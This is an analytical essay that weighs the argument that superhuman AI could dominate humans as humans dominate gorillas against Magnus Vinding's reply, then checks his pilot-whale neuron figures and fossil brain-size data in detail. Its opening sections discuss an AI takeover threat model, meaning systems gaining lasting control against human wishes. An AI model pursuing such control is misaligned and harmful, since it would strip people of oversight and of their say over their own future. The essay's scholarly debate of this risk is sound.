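# Why human dominance is not explained by brain size or intelligence alone, and what that implies about AI takeover

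## The argument, the argument it answers, and the terms both use

The argument from intelligence, which concerns the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI), starts from the observation that humans control their surroundings and decide the fate of other species. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals. If people build machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines could gain the kind of power over humans that humans now have over gorillas. Defenders of the argument most fear a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the human future against human wishes.

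The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022) and treats the prediction as natural.

Magnus Vinding disputes the argument's starting account of human success in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argues that human power comes from a large brain together with hands, speech, upright walking and an enormous stock of tools, and that none of these achieves much without the others. His critique answers, paragraph by paragraph, Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for readers who want to do as much good as they can.

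### The argument from intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a short version of the argument in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*. Humanity, he wrote, dominates because of the ingenuity of its brains, not its muscles or teeth. Brains also produced the complex social organisation and accumulated technical and scientific advances on which civilisation rests. Machines could in principle process information as well as nervous systems do, or better, so humans might not keep this advantage. The Oxford Martin School's summary of his 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, adds a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

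Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, needs only a sentence. Human intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; people will build systems with superhuman intelligence; people therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things far more powerful than they are. With the unstated step written in, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
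2. Greater intelligence brings dominance in general, and not only in the human case.
3. People can build machines more intelligent than humans, and probably will.
4. Such machines would therefore be in a position to dominate humans.

The conclusion is about the power machines would have and leaves open how they would use it. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the consequences would be good or bad.

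Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tells the human part of the story as a fable in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. An observer five million years ago, watching predators evolve teeth and prey evolve shells, would have dismissed the soft-bodied ancestors of humans. They had no claws, armour or venom, and they could neither secrete nor find the steel they would have needed to cut stone. Yet their descendants left footprints on the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that a single "trick" inside the skull let humans tame fire, build aeroplanes and cure smallpox. Some people object that success also takes charisma, or that intelligence is no match for a gun. He replies that they speak as if charisma resided in the kidneys rather than the brain, and "as if guns had grown on trees" rather than being invented by people using their intelligence.

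To support the claim that machines could go well beyond humans, Gloor imagines an open-ended scale with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750, and quotes a remark from Bostrom's book that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, humans were the first species able to start one, and nothing suggests that they are near the upper limit of what is possible. Russell distrusts any such scale for machines because their abilities can be very uneven. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. The argument doesn't depend on a scale, however, since it requires only that machines surpass humans in whichever abilities bring power.

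The general claim that intelligence brings dominance has weaker support, because humans are only one example. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an online forum, discusses others. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards fairly often kill them, and chimpanzees do not remake the forest to suit themselves. The post tentatively suggests that humans crossed some qualitative divide that chimpanzees did not, and that nobody knows whether a second divide lies between humans and future AI. A commenter adds an example from game theory. When two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who has visibly committed to going straight beats a more thoughtful opponent, whose best response is to swerve. These examples show that we cannot simply assume the more intelligent side will win, but they do not refute the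 argument, since its defenders can say that they have in mind a far wider gap than the one between chimpanzees and leopards.

Popular retellings often attribute human dominance to brain size, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky attribute it to intelligence. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), for example, traces human domination of the world to the evolution of much bigger brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but says that this "tells us very little" because most of the difference almost certainly lies in how the brain works. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner. An objection to the brain-size explanation therefore applies to the newspaper commentary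 but not to Yudkowsky's argument.

### The reply

Vinding's central passage is a response to the remark about the stupidest possible species. He thinks the remark presumes that cognitive ability is all it takes to build an advanced civilisation, and he denies it. In premises, his case is this:

1. Humans have neither the biggest brain nor the biggest cerebral cortex. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain associated with perception, planning and, in humans, language.
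2. Humans do have many unusual traits at once, among them hands capable of fine movement, an upright walk, vocal cords, and a large brain with a large prefrontal cortex.
3. Those traits enabled humans to take over the world only in combination. Remove any one of them from all of humanity, and people would be "almost completely incapable".
4. External tools such as trucks, computers, screwdrivers and the internet are now just as necessary for keeping civilisation going.
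5. Advanced cognitive ability is therefore not the sole driver, or nearly the sole driver, of the ability to achieve goals, and a machine that has more of it will not for that reason alone achieve more than humanity can.

The pilot whale example and the list of traits support the argument independently. Hands and screwdrivers would still be necessary even if the neuron counts were wrong. If the counts are right, they show that having many cortical neurons is not enough for a technological civilisation. They do not show the same about cognitive ability, because that would also require evidence that pilot whales think roughly as well as humans, which a cell count cannot provide.

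Something can also be necessary for human dominance without explaining it. Humans need oxygen, for example, but oxygen does not explain why they manage reserves for gorillas rather than the reverse, because gorillas breathe it too. A trait helps to explain dominance only if humans have it and their rivals lack it or have much less of it. The reply is strongest when it relies on such traits, which is presumably why Vinding calls them unique.

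Defenders of the argument from intelligence can answer that minds made the tools. Oxford University Press, in its description of Bostrom's book, credits human intelligence with bulldozers stronger than any animal's muscles and knives sharper than any animal's teeth. Bostrom writes that every invention has passed through the human intellect. Vinding accepts that genius contributed and adds that earlier tools did too. He argues that technology grew fast because people used an ever larger collection of tools to make new ones, and that no single person today knows more than a tiny part of how to make better machines. Both claims can be true, because people can depend on tools that human thought produced, as a surgeon depends on a knife to operate.

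Yudkowsky addresses a version of this difficulty in a long imagined exchange about why humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees do not. He observes that the more credit we give to writing or large populations, the less remains for individual brains. One speaker objects that the causes depend on each other, since writing would not have led to science without human intelligence. This is close to Vinding's own view. When causes multiply each other's effects, there is no uniquely right way to divide the credit, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

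### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" to mean two different things. The first is cognitive ability, which is how well a single human, animal or artificial mind performs thinking tasks. The second is goal-achieving ability, which is the range of goals a person, group or system can achieve with all the tools and help available to it. A chess grandmaster alone on an island loses most of her goal-achieving ability even though her cognitive ability is unchanged.

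Bostrom's 2009 essay uses "intelligence" in a broad cognitive sense that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell also defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. His two definitions are similar enough that a reader can move from one to the other without noticing.

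The following argument uses "intelligent" in two senses: "AI systems are becoming more intelligent every year, and the most intelligent agents shape the future, so AI systems will come to shape the future." The evidence for the first clause is usually performance on tests of thinking. The second clause is plausible because "the most intelligent agents" there means those best able to get what they want. In exact terms, the premises are that AI systems are gaining cognitive ability and that the agents with the greatest goal-achieving ability shape the future. To reach the conclusion that AI systems will shape the future, the argument also needs the premise that enough cognitive ability brings superior goal-achieving ability, which is the point in dispute. Vinding claims that Gloor's essay switches between the two meanings in roughly this way.

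The same ambiguity can make the argument's starting point look better established than it is. Gloor writes that humans, as the most intelligent animal, completely dominate other animals whenever interests conflict. Under his definition of intelligence, this comes close to saying that the animal best at getting its way gets its way. The claim is informative about causes only if "intelligence" means cognitive ability, and then it needs evidence.

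Vinding separates the two abilities with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would deliver no more energy. People might improve the machines sooner than they otherwise would, but he points out that most machines and energy technologies already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Their efficiency could therefore double at most twice at the low end of that range and once at the high end. The example works well against the idea that more thinking raises every ability immediately, but it is weaker evidence about the long run, because thinking can help in ways other than raising efficiency. A cleverer population could also build more machines or find a different way to reach the same end. Vinding answers that the available energy and equipment would also limit the building of more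 machines.

The forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives a blunter example. If intelligence means getting one's way, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means handling abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists do not run the world. This is a stronger objection to a bookish idea of intelligence than to Bostrom's, since he counts social intuition as cognitive and so could count much of a dictator's skill as intelligence. Both the example and his definition leave out the party, the police and the army, without which that skill would have achieved little.

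Yudkowsky's definitions of intelligence tend to focus on achieving goals. In 2013 he described it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An intelligent system, on this definition, steers events towards outcomes it ranks highly. It does so across many fields, like an engineer who looks at a beehive and a beaver dam and designs a dam with a honeycomb structure. It also finds solutions with less time and computation than natural selection would take. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reduce this to two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count anything that does this work as intelligent, whatever its internal workings. A *Reason* magazine review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this merges understanding with acting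 and so builds the conclusion into the premise. The reviewer notes that an economist can understand markets without directing them.

The definition is not a fallacy in itself. Yudkowsky says that a choice of words doesn't change physical reality, and that a thing able to build on an astronomical scale would matter whatever people called it. But anyone who adopts the definition has more to prove, because exam results show only a machine's cognitive ability. Showing that it can steer the world requires evidence of what it gets done there and with what equipment.

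### Dominance and how to measure it

Dominance here means the control humans have today over the environment and the fate of other species. It belongs to humans together with their tools and institutions. Vinding writes that most animals can do things no single human can, and that humans outlift and outrun them only with technology.

One rough measure of dominance is total weight. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and its domesticated mammals about 630 million, compared with about 20 million for wild land mammals and 40 million for marine mammals. Humans make up a little over a third of all mammal mass, and wild mammals around 6 percent. But weight alone cannot define dominance, because domesticated mammals outweigh the humans who control them. The mass of cattle is evidence of human dominance only because humans decide how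 many cattle there are.

A more direct measure of dominance is dependence, meaning whose choices determine whether a population grows or disappears. Information Matters, retelling Russell's gorilla comparison, reports that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and that conservation work has since brought them back to around 1,000. Their survival depends on human decisions. This measure also applies to an AI takeover, which a comparison of total body mass would miss because software has no body mass.

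Ecologists use "dominant" differently, typically for the species that makes up most of a community's individuals or living mass and whose abundance shapes conditions for everything else, as heather does on a moor. A species can be dominant in this sense with no cognitive ability, so evidence of "ecological dominance" may have nothing to do with the kind of control that the argument from intelligence is meant to explain.

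### Complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

The reply treats hands, language, engines and thinking as components, the traits or tools that together produce human capability. The effect of improving one component depends on how it combines with the others. Economists call two inputs substitutes when one can replace the other, as margarine can replace butter. Inputs are complements when each raises the value of the other, so more of one achieves little when the other is scarce. A bottleneck is the scarce input that limits total output.

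In a footnote about parts of the brain, Yudkowsky gives the example of a household whose every meal is one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes 1 unit of effort to make, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. A household with 54 units can make nine meals, because nine buns take 9 units and nine hot dogs take 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If a magic factory then supplies unlimited buns that take no effort, the household has 9 units left over. It still makes only nine meals, because hot dogs are the bottleneck and the tenth would take 10 units.

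If thinking is like the buns, and so not the scarce component, then abundant machine thinking would change much less than its defenders expect. If it is like the hot dogs, more of it would change a great deal. Bostrom calls human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation, while Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* argues that cognitive ability is not the binding constraint in the present economy. All of them could agree that civilisation needs every component on Vinding's list, but they would still disagree about which one is scarce. Imagining a component's removal cannot settle that, because a household with no buns goes as hungry as one with no hot dogs, whichever is scarce.

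The strength of the connection between inputs also varies. A hot dog needs its bun by assumption, but a person without a screwdriver can often turn the screw with a knife. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Thinking may be an unusual input, because part of what it does is find replacements for whatever is missing. Yudkowsky makes this point by contrasting a pile of uranium bricks, which does nothing about a rod that slows its reaction, with a rational agent, which looks for a way around the obstacle.

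In his reply, Vinding accepts that intelligence matters but rejects the inference from more thinking to proportionally more power. He calls greater cognitive ability "a highly significant factor" and grants that computers already far outdo humans at many thinking tasks. Complementarity can even make thinking more valuable, because a good idea can achieve more with better machines or materials.

### What a judge has to check

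Anyone who wants to know whether the reply succeeds has four things to find out.

1. Is the premise about pilot whales true? This depends on how researchers count neurons, and then on whether the count is any guide to how well an animal thinks.
2. Is each component necessary? A trait that humans needed in order to start a civilisation may not be one they need in order to keep it, and the loss of a trait by one person, whom others can help, is a poor guide to its loss by everyone.
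3. How strong is the complementarity? The answer requires an estimate of how readily other inputs can stand in for a missing one, and of whether thinking or something else is the bottleneck at present.
4. Does the conclusion carry over to AI? Early humans had no trucks or power stations until they built them. An AI system would start in a world that already has both, along with billions of human hands, and Vinding's answer is that humans built this equipment for their own ends and control it.

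## Checking the pilot whale example: how neurons are counted and what the counts show

Vinding's pilot whale figure comes from a study of whales killed in the Faroe Islands. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has 37.2 billion neurons on average. They described this as "almost twice as many as humans", but Vinding says more than twice as many.

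A brain contains neurons, which carry signals, and glial cells, which support them. Researchers estimate the number of neurons by counting a small sample and scaling up. Mortensen and colleagues used stereology, in which researchers count cells in small volumes of sliced tissue. The usual human figure of about 16 billion cortical neurons comes from the isotropic fractionator, in which researchers break the tissue down into an even suspension before counting. The two methods have given results that differ by a factor of four for the same species of whale.

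### Counting in slices

Mortensen and colleagues worked in five steps.

1. They took one hemisphere, chosen at random, from each of ten whales and cut it into slabs 1 cm thick.
2. They laid a grid of points over each slab and counted the points that fell on neocortex. Multiplying that number by the area each point represents and by the slab's thickness gives a volume, which averaged 1,209 cubic centimetres per brain.
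3. They cut tissue from every second slab into about 40 small bars, picked ten of them, and shaved a section 40 micrometres thick from each.
4. Under a microscope, they counted the neurons inside imaginary boxes placed at random in these sections. Each box was 20 micrometres deep and covered 4,500 square micrometres.
5. They divided the number of neurons by the total volume of the boxes to get a density, about 30.9 million per cubic centimetre, and multiplied it by the volume of the neocortex.

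Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represents about 188 million others. The boxes for each whale enclosed a total of roughly 0.006 cubic millimetres of tissue. A sample this small can still be informative if every part of the neocortex has the same chance of selection, just as a poll of a thousand people can describe a country. They put the sampling error at about 8 percent. Their estimates for the ten whales ranged from 29.1 to 46.3 billion neurons, so even the lowest was well above the usual human figures.

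### Counting in suspension

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005. This method estimates the number of cells in a brain from a liquid suspension of their nuclei. In Scientific American, she calls the suspension "brain soup" and says that counting an elephant's brain cells takes about six months. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025), Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues applied the method to the right half of one adult male's brain, obtained through commercial whaling in Iceland.

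1. They divided the cerebral cortex into 148 blocks and separated the grey matter, which holds most of the neurons' cell bodies, from the white matter, which consists mostly of connecting fibres.
2. They ground each block in detergent. This breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, and since each cell has one nucleus, counting nuclei amounts to counting cells.
3. They added a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, and counted the nuclei in four small samples of known volume. Multiplying the average density by the volume of the liquid gave the total number of cells.
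4. They treated part of the liquid with an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. They then checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share had taken up the antibody.
5. They multiplied the number of cells by that share, added up the blocks, and doubled the result to cover both halves of the brain.

The minke whale had 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the 2025 count. *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain* (Eriksen and Pakkenberg, 2007) used stereology to estimate 12.8 billion for the same species. Different definitions of cortex explain almost none of the gap. The 2025 count includes the hippocampus and amygdala, which stereologists leave out of the neocortex, but they add less than 1 percent in this whale.

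### Where "more than twice" comes from

Mortensen and colleagues compared their whale count of 37.2 billion neocortical neurons with a human estimate of about 21 billion, which stereologists had published in 1997. The ratio is 1.8, hence "almost twice". The isotropic fractionator gives 16.3 billion for humans, which raises the ratio to 2.3. "More than twice" therefore results only from dividing a whale count made by stereology by a human count made with the isotropic fractionator.

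This is an easy mistake to make, because popular lists of neuron numbers often mix the methods. It matters here because the two methods' counts differ fourfold for whales but only by about 30 percent for people. Scientific American reports that teams at Vanderbilt University and the University of Nevada, Reno, found comparable results wherever both methods were easy to apply. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019), which itself relied on sliced tissue, also cites comparisons that found no consistent difference when researchers took enough samples. Something specific to the whale studies must therefore explain the fourfold gap.

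### Why the minke whale counts differ

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Based on a drawing in the older paper, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues assume about 20 counting boxes per section and calculate that the average box held less than one neuron. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by members of the same group, put the total at only about 100 boxes, which would mean around two neurons per box.

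Either way, the explanation is incomplete. A small random sample makes some estimates too high and others too low. For all of them to be too high, the boxes must have landed too often in dense tissue, or the counters must have made some other consistent error. In the 2025 study, the densest block of grey matter had 4,510 neurons per milligram, compared with an average of 2,367, so even a sample taken entirely from that block would have overstated the total by a factor of only 1.9. Density varies far more between the layers of the cortex than between blocks, so boxes placed unevenly across the layers could have caused a larger error, but nobody has shown that this happened.

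Part of the gap comes from a difference in grey matter volume, not from how the neurons were counted. Eriksen and Pakkenberg's whales had 1,622 cubic centimetres of grey matter, according to Kazu and colleagues, whereas the whale in the 2025 study had 1,136.5 grams, or about 1,100 cubic centimetres. In grey matter alone, the older neuron count is 4.8 times the newer one. Volume accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and neuron density accounts for the remaining factor of 3.2.

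Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also argue that their method cannot be losing cells, because its results agree with the older study's count of glia. They found 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex, about a third of which belong to blood vessels, and call this "an excellent match" to the older study's 98.2 billion glial cells. But the 133.5 billion includes white matter, while stereologists measure only the grey matter of the neocortex. The grey matter of the 2025 whale contained only 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells. Subtracting a third for blood vessels leaves about 32 billion glial cells, a third of the older figure. The comparison therefore does not support the newer method, since the older study found far more glial cells as well as far more neurons.

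The antibody may also have missed some neurons. The team fixed the brain for three days, soaked it in sugar solution for two weeks and then stored it at −20°C. If a neuron no longer took up the antibody after this treatment, it would be counted as a non-neuronal cell. For the older figure of 12.8 billion neurons to be right, the antibody would have to have missed about four neurons in every five, so that about 10 billion of the 47.5 billion grey-matter cells classed as non-neuronal were actually neurons. The team's other checks might not reveal such an error. The team notes that non-neuronal cells are as dense in this whale as in other mammals, but reclassifying 10 billion of the 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells as neurons would lower that density by less than 8 percent.

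Results from the cerebellum, at the back of the brain and best known for coordinating movement, are better evidence that the antibody worked. The antibody marked about 71 percent of the nuclei there, which gave a count of 54.2 billion neurons, roughly what the team expected for a cerebellum of that size. This makes a general failure very unlikely, though the antibody could still have failed only in the cortex.

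Researchers on both sides had earlier work or views to defend. Herculano-Houzel helped invent the isotropic fractionator, co-wrote the prediction that the 2025 study tested, and edits the journal that published the result, although the journal excluded her from the review. Her co-author Paul Manger has long argued that whales evolved large brains to keep warm and are not unusually intelligent. On the other side, Eriksen and Pakkenberg co-wrote both the minke whale and the pilot whale estimates, so a fault in their procedure could affect both.

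The lower figure is still better supported for the minke whale, because the team processed the entire hemisphere instead of assuming that a few tiny samples were typical of it. The study covers only one animal, but individuals of a species usually differ by 20 to 50 percent, much less than the gap between the figures.

### From minke whales to pilot whales

Minke whales are baleen whales and pilot whales are toothed whales, two groups that began to diverge about 30 million years ago. Applying the minke result to pilot whales therefore requires a further assumption, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge.

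The tested prediction came from hoofed animals, the closest living relatives of whales. Kazu and colleagues counted neurons in a pig, a springbok, a blesbok, a greater kudu and a giraffe. They found that across hoofed species, as in rodents and several other groups, the number of neurons in the cortex increases more slowly than its mass. Their equation is N = e^17.327 × M^0.590, where N is the number of cortical neurons and M is the mass of the cortex in grams. Doubling the mass multiplies the number of neurons by 2^0.590, or about 1.5. For a cortex of 2,045 grams, the equation gives 3.0 billion neurons.

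That cortex came from a short-finned pilot whale, a different species from the one in the Faroe Islands study. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use a similar equation based on the mass of the whole brain. The ten Faroese brains weighed 3,608 grams on average. For a brain of that mass, the equation gives about 3.5 billion neurons, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' estimate.

The prediction for pilot whales extrapolates far from the hoofed animals, since the largest adult among them, the kudu, had a cortex of only 212 grams. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel recalls predicting that an African elephant might have as few as 3 billion cortical neurons, but the group later counted 5.6 billion. An error of the same proportion would raise the figure for long-finned pilot whales to about 6.5 billion, still well below the human number.

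A direct count of a pilot whale's cortical neurons, made with the isotropic fractionator, contradicts the prediction. The blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026) reports that Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 doctoral dissertation gave 11.8 billion cortical neurons for a short-finned pilot whale, about four times the predicted number. The 2025 paper's table lists only the prediction for that species. When the blogger asked about the discrepancy, Herculano-Houzel replied that the brain had been in preservative for a very long time and that its nuclei glowed by themselves under the microscope, so the team could count nuclei but could not be sure what fraction were neurons. She added that the group had a better specimen from a beluga, another toothed whale, but had not yet counted its neurons.

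Her explanation is plausible, but the true number could still be higher or lower. Her explanation also shows that old tissue can make neurons hard to identify with this method, which is a more severe form of the concern about the minke whale. Even if the 11.8 billion figure is correct, it is less than three quarters of the human count.

Ridgway and colleagues provide the main support for high neuron counts. They used counts made in the 1980s to measure neuron density at two sites in each hemisphere in several toothed whales, then multiplied each average density by the area and thickness of the cortex. They concluded that the killer whale has more cortical neurons than any other mammal, about 43 billion. The choice of site makes a large difference, since one killer whale site had 12,374 neurons per cubic millimetre and the other had 20,165.

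Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that these averages give all the layers equal weight, although the outermost layer is thick and has very few neurons. They are right that this inflates the average, but correcting for it makes only a modest difference. If the outermost layer filled a third of the cortex and the other five shared the rest equally, the killer whale's average neuron density would fall from 16,270 to about 13,100 and its total neuron count to about 35 billion. The total could be as low as the 4.7 billion the group predicts for killer whales only if the counts within the layers were also badly wrong.

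Yet the same measurements cast doubt on the pilot whale figure. Ridgway and colleagues found nearly the same neuron density in the bottlenose dolphin, whose brain weighed 1,559 grams, and the killer whale, whose brain weighed 6,215 grams. Pilot whales belong to the same family and have brains between these sizes, so we would expect a density of around 16,600 neurons per cubic millimetre, but Mortensen and colleagues reported 30,900. At the lower density, the neocortex they measured would hold about 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as stereologists find in humans. Ridgway and colleagues also call the 14.9 billion neurons that Pakkenberg's group reported for the small harbour porpoise "rather extreme", and cite the suggestion that the group sampled too few cells.

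In the 1950s, Donald Tower counted cells through the full depth of a fin whale's cortex and found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram. At that density, a pilot whale's neocortex would contain 8 or 9 billion neurons. Estimates for pilot whales run from about 3 billion to 37 billion, and only the highest is clearly above the human count. The evidence favours a number below the human count, but a count from a fresh toothed whale brain could change that.

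### How humans rank

The table below lists species by brain mass. Most of the brain masses and the isotropic fractionator figures come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The shares of body mass are rough because they use typical adult weights.

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Brain as share of body mass | Cortical neurons, sliced tissue (billions) | Cortical neurons, isotropic fractionator (billions) |
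|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whale | 6,052 | 0.2% | 43 | 4.7 (predicted) |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 0.1% | no figure | 5.6 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 0.2% | 37.2 | 3.5 (predicted) |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 | 0.2% | no figure | 3.0 (predicted); 11.8 (old tissue) |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 0.04% | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 2% | 21 | 16.3 |
| Gorilla | 574 | 0.5% | no figure | 9 (estimated) |
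| Chimpanzee | 449 | 1% | no figure | 6–7 |
| Orangutan | 422 | 0.7% | no figure | 8 (estimated) |

Brain mass does not track dominance, whichever method of counting neurons is right. Five species in the table have heavier brains than humans, yet humans dominate all five. Vinding is also right that humans do not have the biggest cerebral cortex, if "biggest" means heaviest. A minke whale's cortex weighs about twice as much as a human's.

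Humans do come first in brain mass relative to body mass. Since large animals generally have proportionally smaller brains, biologists prefer the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. Mortensen and colleagues give about 7 for humans, 2.39 for long-finned pilot whales and more than 4 for some other dolphins. However, breeding animals to be heavier lowers their quotient even if their brains stay the same. Kazu and colleagues found that the domestic pig they studied had a much larger body than its brain mass would suggest, probably because of domestication.

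The ranking by cortical neurons depends on how the neurons are counted. Humans come third in the sliced-tissue column, behind killer whales and long-finned pilot whales, but first in the isotropic fractionator column, even if the disputed count of 11.8 billion is correct. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, which explains how a fairly small brain can come first. In most mammals, neuron density is much lower in species with a larger cortex, but in primates it hardly falls. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues calculate that a primate with a cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would have 35.9 billion neurons, eleven times as many as the whale has.

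Vinding's example therefore fails as stated. The "more than twice" figure compares counts made with two different methods, and the better-supported counts suggest that pilot whales probably have fewer cortical neurons than humans. He can still cite whales and elephants as evidence that brain size doesn't explain human dominance, but he can't use them to show that a species with more cortical neurons than humans failed to build a civilisation.

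The lower counts also support the argument from intelligence, because they make humans exceptional in a part of the brain closely tied to thinking. But they don't show that neuron counts explain human dominance. Gorillas come second to humans in the isotropic fractionator column, with more than half as many cortical neurons, yet their survival depends on human decisions. Control over other species might require a minimum number of neurons between 9 and 16 billion. The table fits that explanation, but it also fits an explanation based on any other trait that humans have and gorillas lack.

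### What a neuron count leaves out

Researchers use neuron number as a proxy for cognitive ability, which is hard to measure directly. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues consider it the best anatomical proxy across vertebrates. Mortensen and colleagues, who studied pilot whales, reasoned instead that if a whale has nearly twice as many neocortical neurons as a human, the number cannot explain why humans think better.

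According to the 2025 paper, the high whale counts, if correct, would negate the hypothesis that the number of cortical neurons is the most direct predictor of cognitive ability. It would be circular to reject those counts because they conflict with the hypothesis and then cite the human lead as evidence for it. The case for the lower counts has to be based on the counting methods.

The proxy also depends on neurons doing similar work in every species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that cortical neurons in minke whales have shorter, less branched dendrites (the extensions that receive signals) than those in giraffes. All of the whale neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35 percent of neurons in hoofed animals, so some of their energy may go into warming the brain. The whale cortex also has at most a trace of the fourth layer, which receives most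 of the incoming sensory information in primates. Ridgway and colleagues warn that differences in how researchers preserved the brains may exaggerate such contrasts, and they leave open how to compare neurons across species.

It also matters which neurons we count. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons in its whole brain, three times the human total, but nearly 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues think the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may serve its trunk or its very low-pitched calls, so they leave them out when comparing cognitive ability. But Ridgway and colleagues point to human studies that connect the cerebellum with attention, language and working memory, and they estimate that a bottlenose dolphin has about 20 percent more cerebellar neurons than a human. Within the cortex, some areas mainly handle the senses and movement,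 while others combine information, so two species with the same number of cortical neurons could differ widely in how many they have for combining information.

Behaviour is more direct evidence of intelligence than neuron counts, and the two do not match closely. Magpies have far fewer neurons than dolphins, but they recognise themselves in mirrors, as some dolphins do. Mortensen and colleagues write that the cognitive abilities of long-finned pilot whales are unknown. Their best-studied relative, the bottlenose dolphin, can learn in captivity to understand symbols, interpret images and judge which of two quantities is smaller. Manger disputes that such results show any special intelligence, and notes that dolphins do not reach the highest stage in tests of whether an animal understands that a hidden object still exists.

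## Comparing brain size and individual ability among modern humans, extinct humans and apes

Whales differ from humans in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains human dominance. Apes and extinct humans are closer comparisons because both groups have hands, and extinct humans also walked upright. Fossil skulls show how large brains were when new tools appeared, and experiments show which problems living apes can solve.

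### Brain volume and technology through time

Researchers estimate the brain size of an extinct species from the space inside its skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiled the average volumes in the table below. It gives an average of 405 millilitres (ml) for living chimpanzees, so a modern human brain is a little over three times as large.

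| Years ago | Species | Average brain volume (ml) | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, perhaps the earliest known relative on the human side | 360–370 | No known stone tools |
| By 2.8 million | Australopiths, small-brained upright walkers | 420–510 | First stone tools |
| 1.8–1.5 million | *Homo ergaster* | 825 | Handaxes |
| 600,000–200,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | Throwing spears, tools with handles, shelters |
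| 300,000 | *Homo naledi* | 512 | Unclear |
| 300,000–12,000 | *Homo sapiens* before farming | 1,499 | Finer stone tools, later symbols |
| 175,000–40,000 | Neanderthals | 1,415 | Stone tools struck from prepared cores |
| 100,000 | *Homo floresiensis* | 426 | Stone tools |
| Today | *Homo sapiens* | 1,330 | Farming, industry, computers |

Brains stayed close to chimpanzee size for most of those seven million years. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. Technology advanced at roughly the same times. Handaxes appeared during the earlier period of growth, and Tattersall and colleagues see few new ideas for a long time afterwards. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that the number of steps needed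 to make a stone tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. The first stone tools are an exception, since australopiths made them more than half a million years before brains began to grow.

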